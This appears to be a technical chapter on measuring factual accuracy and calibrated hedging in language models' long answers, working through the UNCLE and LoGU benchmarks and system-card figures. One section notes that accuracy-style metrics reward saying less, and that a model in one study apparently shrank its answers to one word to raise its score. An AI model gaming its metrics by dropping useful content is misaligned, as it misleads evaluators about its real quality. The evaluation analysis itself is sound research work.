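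The most serious problem for long answers is that a model can answer a question correctly on its own and still get the same fact wrong in a paragraph. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, put the same 3,000 questions to 16 fairly small models, once separately and once in groups of five within a longer request. For nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong only 73% to 78% of the time. In most of the other cases, the separate answer was right and the long one was wrong. Accuracy also fell steadily with position, from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth.

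So when a model expresses doubt about the fifth fact in a long answer, the doubt may be sensible even if the model can answer a short question about the same fact. A test based on short questions would mark that doubt as misplaced. An evaluator could reduce this problem by also asking for the fact within a long answer, instructing the model to commit to a best guess, and checking that guess.

Another approach is to have the model judge its own claims. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, split answers from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models of that period into claims and asked each model whether its own claims were correct. The models judged some of their unsupported claims to be incorrect, so a hedge would have been appropriate when they first stated them. They also rejected some of their supported claims, so their verdicts are an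 imperfect measure of knowledge.

### Known and unknown points in UNCLE

In an open-ended biography, each model chooses which facts to mention and which to doubt, so two models' UA scores may concern quite different facts. UNCLE avoids this by listing the points that an answer must cover, which it calls aspects. One prompt asks for a paragraph on the film *V for Vendetta* that includes its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each aspect also has its own short question and a reference answer from Wikidata, an open database of facts. (A fixed list also makes it harder to collect credit by doubting trivia.)

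The benchmark has 3,932 long questions about 1,066 subjects in five domains: biographies, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. More than 20,000 short questions go with them. Yang and colleagues told each of the ten models they tested to "express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about", so the results don't measure spontaneous hedging.

Each aspect counts as known or unknown depending on the five attempts at its short question. GPT-4o then labels each aspect of the long answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, which gives six groups. In the table below, a subscript 1 marks known aspects and 0 marks unknown ones.

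| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | S₁ | N₁ | U₁ |
| Unknown | S₀ | N₀ | U₀ |

A model that expressed itself perfectly would have every aspect in S₁ or U₀. Yang and colleagues calculate five measures from the table:

Factual accuracy: FA = (S₁ + S₀) / (S₁ + S₀ + N₁ + N₀)

Uncertain accuracy: UA = U₀ / (U₁ + U₀)

Known-to-correct rate = S₁ / (S₁ + N₁ + U₁)

Unknown-to-uncertain rate = U₀ / (S₀ + N₀ + U₀)

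Expression accuracy = (S₁ + U₀) / (all aspects)

At least two of these rates are needed to describe how well a model hedges. A model that expresses doubt about everything has a perfect unknown-to-uncertain rate but a known-to-correct rate of zero. Llama-3-8B came close to this on the short questions after Yang and colleagues showed it pairs of good and bad example answers. It expressed doubt on 92% of the unknown aspects but answered only 14% of the known ones correctly.

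Two annotators checked 100 samples and agreed with GPT-4o's labels for long answers 95% of the time. The labelling instructions are unusual in that the judge counts a required aspect as incorrect if the answer doesn't mention it, so N₁ and N₀ include omissions as well as false statements. A partly right answer counts as correct if nothing in it is false. The reference answers can also be incomplete. For *V for Vendetta*, the only distribution format listed is video on demand, so a model that mentions DVDs could be marked incorrect.

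### What UNCLE found in older models

The models in UNCLE date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but they still show how the measures behave. The table gives results for long answers, in percent.

| Model | FA | UA | Unknown-to-uncertain | Known-to-correct | Expression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 74.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
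| Llama-3-70B | 70.2 | 40.0 | 0.8 | 85.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.0 | 41.2 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on long answers | 51.5 | 59.6 | 40.7 | 57.6 | 51.1 |

Without special training, none of the ten models expressed doubt on more than 6% of the aspects it didn't know, even though the prompt asked them to. GPT-4 reached 6% and also had the highest expression accuracy, at 74.8%. Almost all of that score comes from correctly stating facts it knew. If it had stated the same facts and never expressed doubt, it would have scored about 74%. Expression accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare hedging between a model that knows a lot and one that knows little.

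The UA column has a similar problem. The paper's text is inconsistent about whether open or closed models hedge more accurately, but in its results table UA was 37% to 58% for the six open models and 8% to 32% for the four closed ones. This is probably partly because some of the open models had less knowledge, so even a random hedge was more likely to be about an unknown aspect.

The two Llama models have almost the same UA scores, 40.0% and 41.2%, but different baselines. The baseline is the share of aspects that are unknown. Readers can calculate it from the published figures because expression accuracy is the average of the known-to-correct and unknown-to-uncertain rates, weighted by the number of aspects in each group. The share is about 23% for the 70B model and 38% for the 8B model, so the larger model placed its few hedges much better than chance, and the smaller one only slightly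 better.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on long answers in which expressions of doubt replaced false claims, then trained it to prefer well-placed doubt to misplaced doubt. The unknown-to-uncertain rate rose from 1.1% to 40.7%, compared with 13.4% after training on short questions alone. But the known-to-correct rate fell from 81.6% to 57.6%, and factual accuracy from 58.0% to 51.5%.

It may seem odd that accuracy fell when the model hedged more and placed its hedges better. Working backwards from the published rates again gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 aspects:

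| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, before training | 50 | 11 | 1 |
| Unknown, before training | 7 | 31 | 0 |
| Known, after training | 35 | 15 | 11 |
| Unknown, after training | 3 | 20 | 16 |

The training worked as intended on 16 unknown aspects, but it also made the model express uncertainty about roughly 10 more known ones. The number of known aspects that the model got wrong or left out rose from 11 to 15. The model made about 19 fewer correct statements and only 6 fewer incorrect ones, so its accuracy fell. Omissions may explain some of the loss, since the judge counts them as incorrect.

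Expression accuracy hardly changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%, because the gain on unknown aspects nearly cancelled the loss on known ones. Someone who saw only that figure would think the training had no effect. Whether it helped depends on how much correct information a reader would give up to avoid a false statement, and expression accuracy gives equal weight to a well-placed doubt and a correct fact.

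The table also shows that the five-attempt test can label an aspect "unknown" even when the model can produce the right answer. Before training, the model correctly stated about 7 of the 38 aspects that it had got wrong in all five direct attempts, though luck and the judge's leniency toward partial answers could account for some of these.

### Whether unprompted hedges mark errors

Most people who use a model don't tell it to express uncertainty. In a study with hypotheses registered in advance, Sadi and colleagues tested what five open models do without that instruction. They asked 142 short factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters coded the hedging by hand.

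Most wrong answers (75.3%) carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information, but they were too rare to help much. Going by the published figures, a user who ignored every hedged answer would have reduced the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. The wording scored 0.56 at separating wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

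The models also usually failed to signal when they were guessing what a question meant. When the key detail was missing, they asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. They hedged 27% of these wrong answers, not much more than the 22% of wrong answers they hedged when the question was complete.

These results come from short answers, and long ones may differ. The instruction in the system prompt was to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The unhedged group includes answers with weak hedges such as "likely", so the 75.3% would be lower under a broader definition of hedging.

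Hedging was an even weaker sign of error in a study of a much narrower field. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) collected 5,460 free-text answers to questions about MRI physics and scanner operation from three proprietary models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and one open model (Llama 3.3 70B). For all four models, hedging language predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance. Even the best model got only 61% right, so every model had many wrong answers it could have hedged.

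Hedges can be much more informative in a system designed to produce them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports on a system whose answers include a separate "as far as I know" claim. With a Qwen model, these claims were right 79.9% of the time when the model said it was confident, 41.7% when it wrote "likely" or "I believe", and 28.3% when it wrote "possibly" or "not sure". A Llama model showed the same order. But the Qwen model used no hedge word in 67% of its answers. Those answers were right 58.7% of the time and, by simple arithmetic, contained nearly three quarters of its errors.

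The prompt can therefore change U as much as the choice of model does. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited "I don't know", the share of wrong answers that stayed wrong and confident under every rephrasing fell from 36% to 4%. The share where the model never got the answer right but expressed doubt at least once rose from 2% to 32%. Evaluators should leave the instruction out to measure what ordinary users will see, and include it to test whether the model can recognise when it doesn't know the answer. If they include it, they should print the exact wording next to the scores.

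## Why the accuracy share and the error count can disagree

Factual accuracy (FA) and the number of incorrect claims (N) could rank two models in opposite orders even if a pipeline split every answer perfectly and labelled every claim correctly. This is because N tends to rise with the number of claims a model makes, while FA, as a ratio, adjusts for length.

### How errors grow with length

The link between the two measures follows from the definition of FA. Since FA = S / (S + N), the number of firm claims in an answer is S / FA, and subtracting the supported ones leaves the incorrect ones:

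N = S / FA − S = S × (1 − FA) / FA

At 80% accuracy there is one incorrect claim for every four supported ones, and at 90% there is one for every nine. If accuracy stays the same, an answer with twice as many supported claims also has twice as many incorrect ones.

Suppose a different model answers the request from the first section's invented example at greater length than answer A, and call its answer C.

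| | Answer A | Answer C |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (S) | 16 | 45 |
| Incorrect claims (N) | 4 | 5 |
| Firm claims in total | 20 | 50 |
| Factual accuracy | 80% | 90% |

C's accuracy is ten points higher than A's, but C has five errors and A has four. C's error share is half of A's, but C is two and a half times as long, so it has 1.25 times as many errors. With 50 claims, C would need 92% accuracy to have only four errors. A longer answer has fewer errors only if its error share shrinks by a larger factor than its length grows.

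Most readers would probably take C, which offers 29 more correct claims for one more mistake. But someone who can't tell the mistakes from the rest, and copies the whole answer into a report, will publish five errors instead of four. (The LoGU results, which the next section works through, contain real disagreements of this kind.)

### What a model gains by saying less

Suppose a model adds one more firm claim to an answer, and the claim has probability p of being right. The expected accuracy becomes (S + p) / (S + N + 1), which is higher than the old accuracy, FA = S / (S + N), exactly when p is greater than FA. The expected number of errors rises by 1 − p unless the claim is certain to be right.

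A claim that is 85% likely to be right would therefore raise the expected accuracy of answer A and lower that of answer C. This is strange, because the claim is equally useful to a reader in either answer. For a more accurate model, a claim must be more likely to be right before including it improves the score.

The next table shows what happens when a model knows five relevant facts and adds them to its answer from most to least certain.

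| Claims included | Chance that the newest is right | Expected accuracy | Expected errors | Expected correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 95% | 97% | 0.06 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 90% | 95% | 0.16 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 80% | 91% | 0.36 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 60% | 85% | 0.76 | 4.24 |

Each new claim is less certain than the average of those before it, so accuracy falls with every claim added. A model could maximize FA by stating only its most certain claim, and minimize N by saying nothing. Neither measure accounts for the last column, where the five-claim answer gives the reader over four times as much information as the one-claim answer.

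The formulas create these incentives, but a model follows them only if its training or instructions push it toward the score. This seems to have happened to the model that gave one-word answers in Amatya and colleagues' study. The usual remedy is to score coverage as well, which a later section describes.

### The share of answers with at least one error

The response-level error rate depends even more visibly on length. If each claim has probability e of being wrong, and errors occur independently, then an answer with n claims is free of errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one error is:

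1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Claims in the answer | 4% of claims wrong | 1% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 56% | 18% |
| 40 | 80% | 33% |
| 100 | 98% | 63% |

If a model cut its share of incorrect claims from 4% to 1% but made four times as many claims per response, the share of responses with at least one incorrect claim would barely change (34% with 10 claims, 33% with 40).

A low claim-level error rate can therefore coexist with a fairly high chance that an answer contains an error. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, gives a hallucination rate below 1% in five fields, including law and finance, when the model could browse the web. If that rate is a share of claims, as in OpenAI's GPT-5 tests, and it were exactly 1%, about a third of 40-claim answers would contain at least one error. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2, it noted that claim-level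 error rates are far lower than response-level ones because most answers contain many claims.

Real errors are not independent, though. A model that confuses two companies will probably get several facts wrong in one answer and none in the next. When errors cluster like this, fewer answers contain an error than the formula predicts.

The effect is large in *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 230 real requests for financial information and analysis. It tests 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. An automated auditor checks each claim against the material the system retrieved and, where that isn't enough, against outside sources. If the retrieved material doesn't support a claim, the claim is labelled hallucinated when other evidence refutes it and unverified when the auditor can't settle it either way. Both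 count as "unconfirmed", so an unconfirmed claim isn't necessarily false.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers of one model, Kimi K3, into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. Kimi K3's claims were therefore about equally reliable at every length, which a reader could not tell from the first pair of figures alone. Zhou and colleagues caution that length may not be the cause. Harder requests could lead to both longer answers and more unconfirmed claims.

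Kimi K3's answers average 72.9 claims, of which 4.25% are unconfirmed. If errors were independent, about 96% of answers of that length would contain at least one unconfirmed claim. The actual figure for all its answers is 60.9%. For GPT-5.6 Sol running on Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, the same formula gives 69%, and the actual figure is 26.5%. Using an average length makes the predictions somewhat too high, but most of the gap is probably because errors cluster in certain answers. The tenth of questions with the most unconfirmed claims accounted for 62% of Kimi K3's total and 80% of Sol's. The formula helps explain how length matters, but evaluators should measure the share of answers with an unconfirmed claim directly rather than calculate it from the claim-level rate.

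The benchmark also contains a clear reversal between two harnesses running the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| | On Pi | On WorkBuddy |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 126.8 | 41.6 |
| Hallucinated claims | 0.62% | 0.92% |
| Answers with a hallucinated claim | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| Hallucinated claims per answer (calculated) | 0.79 | 0.38 |

A smaller share of Pi's claims are hallucinated, but its answers are three times as long as WorkBuddy's, so more of them contain at least one hallucinated claim. The difference in the share of answers affected is well outside the margin of error, while the 95% intervals for the share of claims overlap slightly. These figures leave out errors that the model copied from a faulty source. With those included, about 0.7% of Pi's claims and 1.4% of WorkBuddy's are wrong, but Pi still makes more errors per answer (0.84, compared with 0.59).

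In this case the longer answers seem to be much better overall. The benchmark also scores how well each answer meets the request and deducts points for factual errors. Pi scores 87.8 out of 100 and WorkBuddy 71.3. Choosing between them by response-level errors alone would mean picking the weaker system.

### OpenAI's measures from GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI's chart from the GPT-5 tests of August 2025, in which the ranking of o3 and GPT-4o reverses, also gives the number of correct claims per answer. For o3, that number is 7.7, and 12.7% of its claims were incorrect, which gives an estimated 7.7 × 0.127 / 0.873 = 1.12 errors per answer.

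| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Errors per answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |

The last column is calculated rather than reported by OpenAI, and it assumes that each percentage pools the claims from all answers. On that assumption, o3 made about 11% more errors per answer than GPT-4o despite its slightly better accuracy, because it made more claims.

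It would be unwise to read much into the 0.2-point difference in accuracy, because the grading model and human checkers agreed on only 75% of claims (OpenAI, *GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. This is reassuring about the grader, but it doesn't make such small gaps reliable. The response-level rate counts only major errors, so o3's worse result on it could come from more serious errors as well as from longer answers.

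Between GPT-4o and its successor, gpt-5-main, the share of incorrect claims fell by 26%, but the calculated number of errors per answer fell by 38%. The error count fell further because gpt-5-main made fewer claims overall, including 13% fewer correct ones. A company that reported only the error count would get credit for making fewer claims as well as for improving accuracy.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributes the smaller improvement to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

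The explanation is plausible, because it takes only a moderate increase in length to produce such a gap. Suppose that "23% more likely to be correct" means a 23% cut in the error rate, and that the older model made 10 claims per answer with 10% of them wrong. With independent errors, 65% of its answers would contain one. If the newer model got 7.7% of its claims wrong, it would need to make only about 12 or 13 claims per answer for the response-level rate to end up just 3% lower. (The starting figures here are invented.)

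Later reports vary in which measures they include. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two tests of the original GPT-5.6 models on conversations in which users had flagged an error. One test measures whether an answer contains any error, and the other whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI reported both rates for the August update, using three sets of difficult prompts, one of them made up of medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets.

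OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again evaluates answers in user-flagged conversations by whether they contain any error and whether they repeat the flagged one. Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in this evaluation. Without a claim-level error rate, readers can't be sure how much of the improvement comes from more reliable claims and how much from fewer claims. On a test of health questions from clinicians, Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and Sol's 3,228, which is some indirect evidence that Astra isn't simply saying less. But those prompts are different, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the number of claims per answer, as it did for GPT-5.

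### Pooling claims or averaging answers

The formula for N works on averages across many answers only if FA is calculated by pooling the claims from all of them. The two answers in the first section, with one claim and twenty claims, average 5.5 supported claims and 5 incorrect ones. The formula correctly gives 5 errors per answer with their pooled accuracy of 52%, but only 1.8 with the average of their separate accuracies, 75%.

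Pooled accuracy is the chance that a claim picked at random from everything the model wrote is correct. It gives every claim equal weight, so long answers count for more. Averaging the answers' accuracy shares weights each answer equally and gives the chance that a claim is correct when we first pick an answer at random and then pick a claim at random from it. This is closer to what a user with one question will experience.

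Choosing between pooling all claims and averaging by question can reverse a ranking. In *AgenticFinBench*, the pooled share of unconfirmed claims is 3.52% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Pi and 3.18% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Codex CLI. Averaged by question, the shares are 2.65% and 3.31%, so Sol goes from slightly worse to slightly better. Sol's pooled share is higher than its average by question because its longer answers had a larger share of unconfirmed claims. Its unconfirmed claims were also more concentrated, with a tenth of the questions accounting for 89% of them, compared with 59% for Opus.

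Clustering also affects the margin of error, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. An evaluation with 230 questions and 10,000 claims therefore provides less information than 10,000 independent claims would. The usual solution is a bootstrap that resamples whole questions. The evaluator draws 230 questions at random from the original 230, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from all the claims in their answers. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the 95% confidence interval. To compare two models, the evaluator uses the same draw of questions for both and records the difference between their scores each time, so that a hard question affects both.

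Resampling individual claims can make the confidence interval far too narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI made 10,626 claims, of which 17.2% were true but had no support in the material it had retrieved. Treating the claims as independent would give an interval of about 16.5% to 17.9%. Zhou and colleagues resampled questions instead and got 10.8% to 23.7%, which is nine times as wide. The 10,626 claims therefore gave about as much precision as 130 independent ones. The difference is usually smaller for hallucinated claims. For DuMate, the system with the highest hallucination rate, resampling questions gives an interval about one and a half times as wide as treating claims as independent.

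Collecting several answers to each prompt doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator resamples only the answers. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its capability tests for GPT-5.2, where it computed intervals by resampling repeated attempts at the same problems. These intervals reflect the model's randomness on those problems but leave out most of the uncertainty about how the model would do on others. For the same reason, an evaluator with a fixed budget will usually learn more from new prompts than from longer answers to the old ones.

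### Dividing by the square root

The hallucination score in FactBench, a benchmark that Bayat and colleagues published in 2025, is a compromise between the error count and the error share. In simplified form, it divides the number of errors in an answer by the square root of the number of claims. Lower scores are better.

Answer A scores 4 / √20, or 0.89, and answer C scores 5 / √50, or 0.71. C does better, as it does on accuracy, but by a smaller margin. Its square-root score is 21% lower than A's, while its error share is 50% lower.

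The score also equals √N × (1 − FA), the geometric mean of the error count and the error share. If an answer becomes four times as long with the same accuracy, the error count quadruples, the error share stays the same and the score doubles. The longer answer would need half the error share to keep the same score.

The score's threshold for adding a claim also falls between those of accuracy and the error count. A new claim improves the expected score if its chance of being wrong is less than about half the answer's current error share. For answer A, the claim must be at least 90% likely to be right, compared with 80% for accuracy, and it must be certain to avoid raising the expected error count. For answer C, the score's threshold is 95%.

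Dividing the number of errors by the square root of the number of claims is a reasonable compromise for ranking answers of very different lengths with a single number, but the square root is hard to justify as a measure of harm. A reader can interpret "5 errors" or "10% of claims are wrong" directly, while a score of 0.71 means little except in comparison with another score. The measure also still rewards saying very little, since an answer with one correct claim gets a perfect score of zero. An evaluator who uses it should still publish the number of claims and the number of errors, so that readers can work out the other measures.

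### Which number suits which reader

Accuracy is the more useful measure for someone who consults a long answer for one or two facts, such as a date or a dose. This reader mainly wants to know how likely a given claim is to be right, and isn't affected by the other 48 claims in answer C.

An editor who has to correct a whole draft before publication will care more about the number of errors than the accuracy share, since each error takes time to find and fix. The total number of claims also matters, because the editor has to check the correct ones too. Answer A has four errors in 20 claims and answer C has five in 50, so C takes more work in total but less per usable fact.

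The response-level rate is best for a reader who needs the whole answer to be right, such as someone preparing a legal filing or a leaflet for patients, which one false statement could spoil. It makes sense to count only major errors here, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, provided the evaluator defines "major" in advance. The rate should also come from answers about as long as those the reader will request, because a rate measured on ten-claim chat replies would greatly understate the risk of error in a forty-claim report.

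None of these measures distinguishes minor errors from serious ones unless the evaluator labels them separately. Zhou and colleagues tested whether severity matters to financial experts by having them compare pairs of answers. On randomly chosen pairs, a score that ignored the claim audit agreed with the experts 67.8% of the time. Deducting a flat 8 points for each hallucinated claim raised agreement to 71.3%, and grading the deductions by severity raised it to 73.3%. The gap was much wider on pairs where the graded deductions had reversed the ranking, with 66.1% agreement for the graded score and 54.7% for the flat deduction. That comparison somewhat favours the graded score, because the pairs were selected by its own reversals. Still, the experts' choices suggest that counting errors is worthwhile and that recording their severity helps, though only slightly on randomly chosen pairs.

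## Reading a published comparison: the LoGU experiment

LoGU is a good paper to practise on, because Yang and colleagues report factual accuracy (FA), uncertain accuracy (UA) and the number of incorrect claims side by side. For one model they also give the average numbers of correct, incorrect and uncertain claims, so readers can check the paper's conclusions against its own counts. (The final version calls UA "uncertain precision" in the main text, but it is the same measure.)

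The two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so LoGU's figures are a poor guide to current models. The same problems of interpretation can arise with any model, however. *Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, uses newer Qwen3 models and a score that, unlike any of LoGU's three measures, also rewards the number of supported claims.

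### How the experiment worked

The questions come from three sets. Bios contains requests for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, LongFact has 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu covers 7,917 subjects that came up in a million real chatbot conversations.

To make training data, Yang and colleagues collected each model's own answers and had GPT-4o split them into claims and check them. GPT-4o then rewrote some of the incorrect claims as statements of uncertainty, so that "born on August 15, 1974" became "I am not sure when she was born", and combined the claims into a smooth answer. Too many such statements would make an answer tiresome to read, so Yang and colleagues aimed for 20% uncertain claims. They had GPT-4o rewrite only enough incorrect claims to reach that share and deleted the other incorrect ones.

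Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate the rewritten answers through supervised fine-tuning. Then, in direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned from pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The rewritten answer ranked first, the original second, and a version that hedged correct claims and stated incorrect ones firmly ranked last.

GPT-4o also split the answers into claims and checked them in the final test. A model that had learned to avoid claims GPT-4o rejects would therefore score well even where GPT-4o was wrong. LoGU defines incorrect claims as refuted ones, but its checking method comes from FActScore, which has only a "not supported" label, so N probably includes some claims that the evidence failed to confirm but didn't refute.

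### The main results for Mistral

Yang and colleagues compared the trained models with four prompting methods: a plain instruction to express uncertainty, the same instruction with ten example answers (few-shot), ten pairs of good and bad answers, and a request to draft and then revise an answer. The table gives FA in percent and the average number of errors per answer.

| Method | Bios: FA | Bios: errors | LongFact: FA | LongFact: errors | WildHallu: FA | WildHallu: errors |
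|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8 | 27.9 | 86.2 | 4.55 | 71.5 | 8.31 |
| Plain instruction | 43.6 | 22.3 | 88.5 | 1.85 | 75.4 | 5.20 |
| Few-shot | 41.7 | 22.8 | 85.6 | 5.58 | 72.6 | 10.1 |
| Paired examples | 40.3 | 25.9 | 86.1 | 5.08 | 73.4 | 9.80 |
| Draft and revise | 38.3 | 27.2 | 86.2 | 4.61 | 72.4 | 8.29 |
| Supervised stage only | 54.5 | 11.4 | 88.6 | 3.21 | 79.2 | 5.73 |
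| Both stages | 65.4 | 6.54 | 91.3 | 2.09 | 84.4 | 3.49 |

On biographies, accuracy rises by 27 points and the number of errors falls by more than three quarters. No prompting method achieves nearly as large an improvement.

The fully trained model has the highest FA on all three datasets, and Yang and colleagues write that it does best on all of them. On LongFact, however, the plain instruction led to fewer errors (1.85, against 2.09) despite its lower accuracy. Since N depends on S and FA, readers can work out the missing number of correct claims, which is about 14 per answer with the plain instruction and 21.8 with the trained model. The prompted model made fewer errors because it made about a third fewer firm claims. Most readers would accept an extra quarter of an error per answer in exchange for seven or eight more facts.

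The few-shot prompt on WildHallu produced the opposite disagreement. FA rose slightly, from 71.5% to 72.6%, but errors also rose, from 8.31 to 10.1 per answer. By the same calculation, correct claims rose from 20.8 to about 26.8, so a prompt meant to make the model more cautious made it say more. The extra claims were about as reliable as the original ones. If the goal is fewer mistakes, the prompt failed, even though FA improved.

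The prompting baselines may also be weaker than they needed to be. Yang and colleagues describe the few-shot examples as expressing uncertainty explicitly, but the sample answer in the paper's appendix, about a Kenyan health company, expresses no doubt. In the paired version, the "good" answer is a shorter version of the "bad" one. The sample revision for the draft-and-revise prompt drops a drug lord's birth date and birthplace without saying they are uncertain. If the other examples are similar, these prompts encouraged the models to omit claims as much as to hedge.

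### Where the errors went

The paper's claim counts for Mistral show what replaced the errors. When pooled, the counts also reproduce the published FA figures, which helps confirm that the two belong together.

| Average per answer | Bios: before | Bios: after | LongFact: before | LongFact: after | WildHallu: before | WildHallu: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 17.7 | 12.3 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
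| Incorrect claims | 27.9 | 6.54 | 4.55 | 2.09 | 8.31 | 3.49 |
| Uncertain claims | none counted | 6.32 | none counted | 5.35 | none counted | 4.50 |
| All claims | 45.6 | 25.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| Length in tokens | 400.6 | 255.9 | 282.6 | 277.9 | 211.9 | 266.7 |

On biographies, the trained model made 21.4 fewer errors per answer but expressed doubt only 6.3 times. Even if every expression of doubt replaced an error, the model left out at least 15 others entirely. So most of the improvement came from saying less, although the paper is about expressing uncertainty.

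The training data explain this, because the model learned to do roughly what its training examples did. An answer with 17.7 correct claims needs only about 4.4 uncertain ones to reach the 20% target. In a typical biography, Yang and colleagues would have rewritten about 4 of the 28 incorrect claims as uncertain and deleted the other 24.

Leaving out a false claim helps the reader, but in a different way from a warning. If an answer gives no birth date, the reader can't tell whether the model was unsure of the date or left it out as unimportant.

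On LongFact, answers averaged 5.35 more expressions of doubt and 2.46 fewer incorrect claims, so hedging could account for all of the reduction in errors. On WildHallu, they averaged 4.50 more expressions of doubt and 4.82 fewer incorrect claims, so hedging could account for nearly all of the reduction. These averages can't prove that doubts replaced errors, because they come from separately written answers and don't track individual claims.

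### Whether the answers stayed comprehensive

According to the LoGU abstract, the method "maintains the comprehensiveness of responses". Yang and colleagues support this by noting that the total number of claims and the length of the answers changed little on LongFact and WildHallu. But that total includes uncertain claims, so "I am not sure when she was born" counts as much as a birth date. The number of correct claims is a better test of comprehensiveness.

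The number of correct claims in biographies fell by 31%. Yang and colleagues don't consider the shorter biographies a problem, because the originals contained so many errors. That is a reasonable defence, but a biography with 12 correct facts is less comprehensive than one with 18.

On LongFact, correct claims fell by 23% while the length hardly changed, so expressions of doubt seem to have taken the place of facts. The original model was already right 86% of the time there. Training removed about 2.5 errors per answer and 6.6 correct claims. (A later section works out how heavily errors must count for such a trade to be worthwhile.)

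The WildHallu results support the statement best, since the model lost 9% of its correct claims there and more than half of its incorrect ones. But the answers also became about a quarter longer, so readers had to read more text for slightly fewer correct claims.

Yang and colleagues don't give these counts for Llama, but they can be estimated in the same way from FA and the number of errors. Correct claims fell from about 22 to 12 on biographies, from 44 to 25 on LongFact, and from 18 to 16.5 on WildHallu. The first two losses are over 40%, much larger than Mistral's.

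Training can shorten answers without losing many correct claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward for factual correctness. On biographies, this training cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. That experiment started with far fewer correct claims per answer than LoGU did, so the two results aren't a fair comparison of the methods. But both methods shortened answers a lot and only LoGU lost many correct claims, so any report of this kind should include the number of correct claims.

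Even that number can fail to reflect a loss of detail, because "She held several senior posts" and "She ran the central bank from 1994 to 2001" could each count as one correct claim. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a small check in which two annotators rated how detailed biographies were, ignoring whether the details were true. They found the biographies from a Mistral model trained for factuality vaguer than the baseline's.

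The gains also nearly disappear when the question specifies what to cover, as in UNCLE. After Yang and colleagues gave Mistral the same kind of training, the model expressed doubt on 37.8% of the UNCLE points it didn't know, up from 2.2%, but FA rose only from 52.7% to 53.3%. The share of known points that it stated correctly fell from 78.9% to 62.2%. UNCLE counts omissions as errors, so a model can't raise its score by leaving out a difficult point. That probably explains much of the difference from LoGU. It may also matter that LoGU's training and test questions come from the same three sets, while the UNCLE questions were new to the model.

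### Comparing uncertain accuracy with chance

The trained Mistral has a UA of 80.7% on biographies and 54.6% on LongFact, but these figures mean little without the UA that random hedging would get. This chance level is roughly the original model's share of incorrect claims (100% minus its FA), about 61% on biographies and 14% on LongFact.

| UA for Mistral, in percent | Chance level | Plain instruction | Supervised stage only | Both stages |
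|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | 61.2 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| LongFact | 13.8 | 29.9 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| WildHallu | 28.5 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 61.8 |

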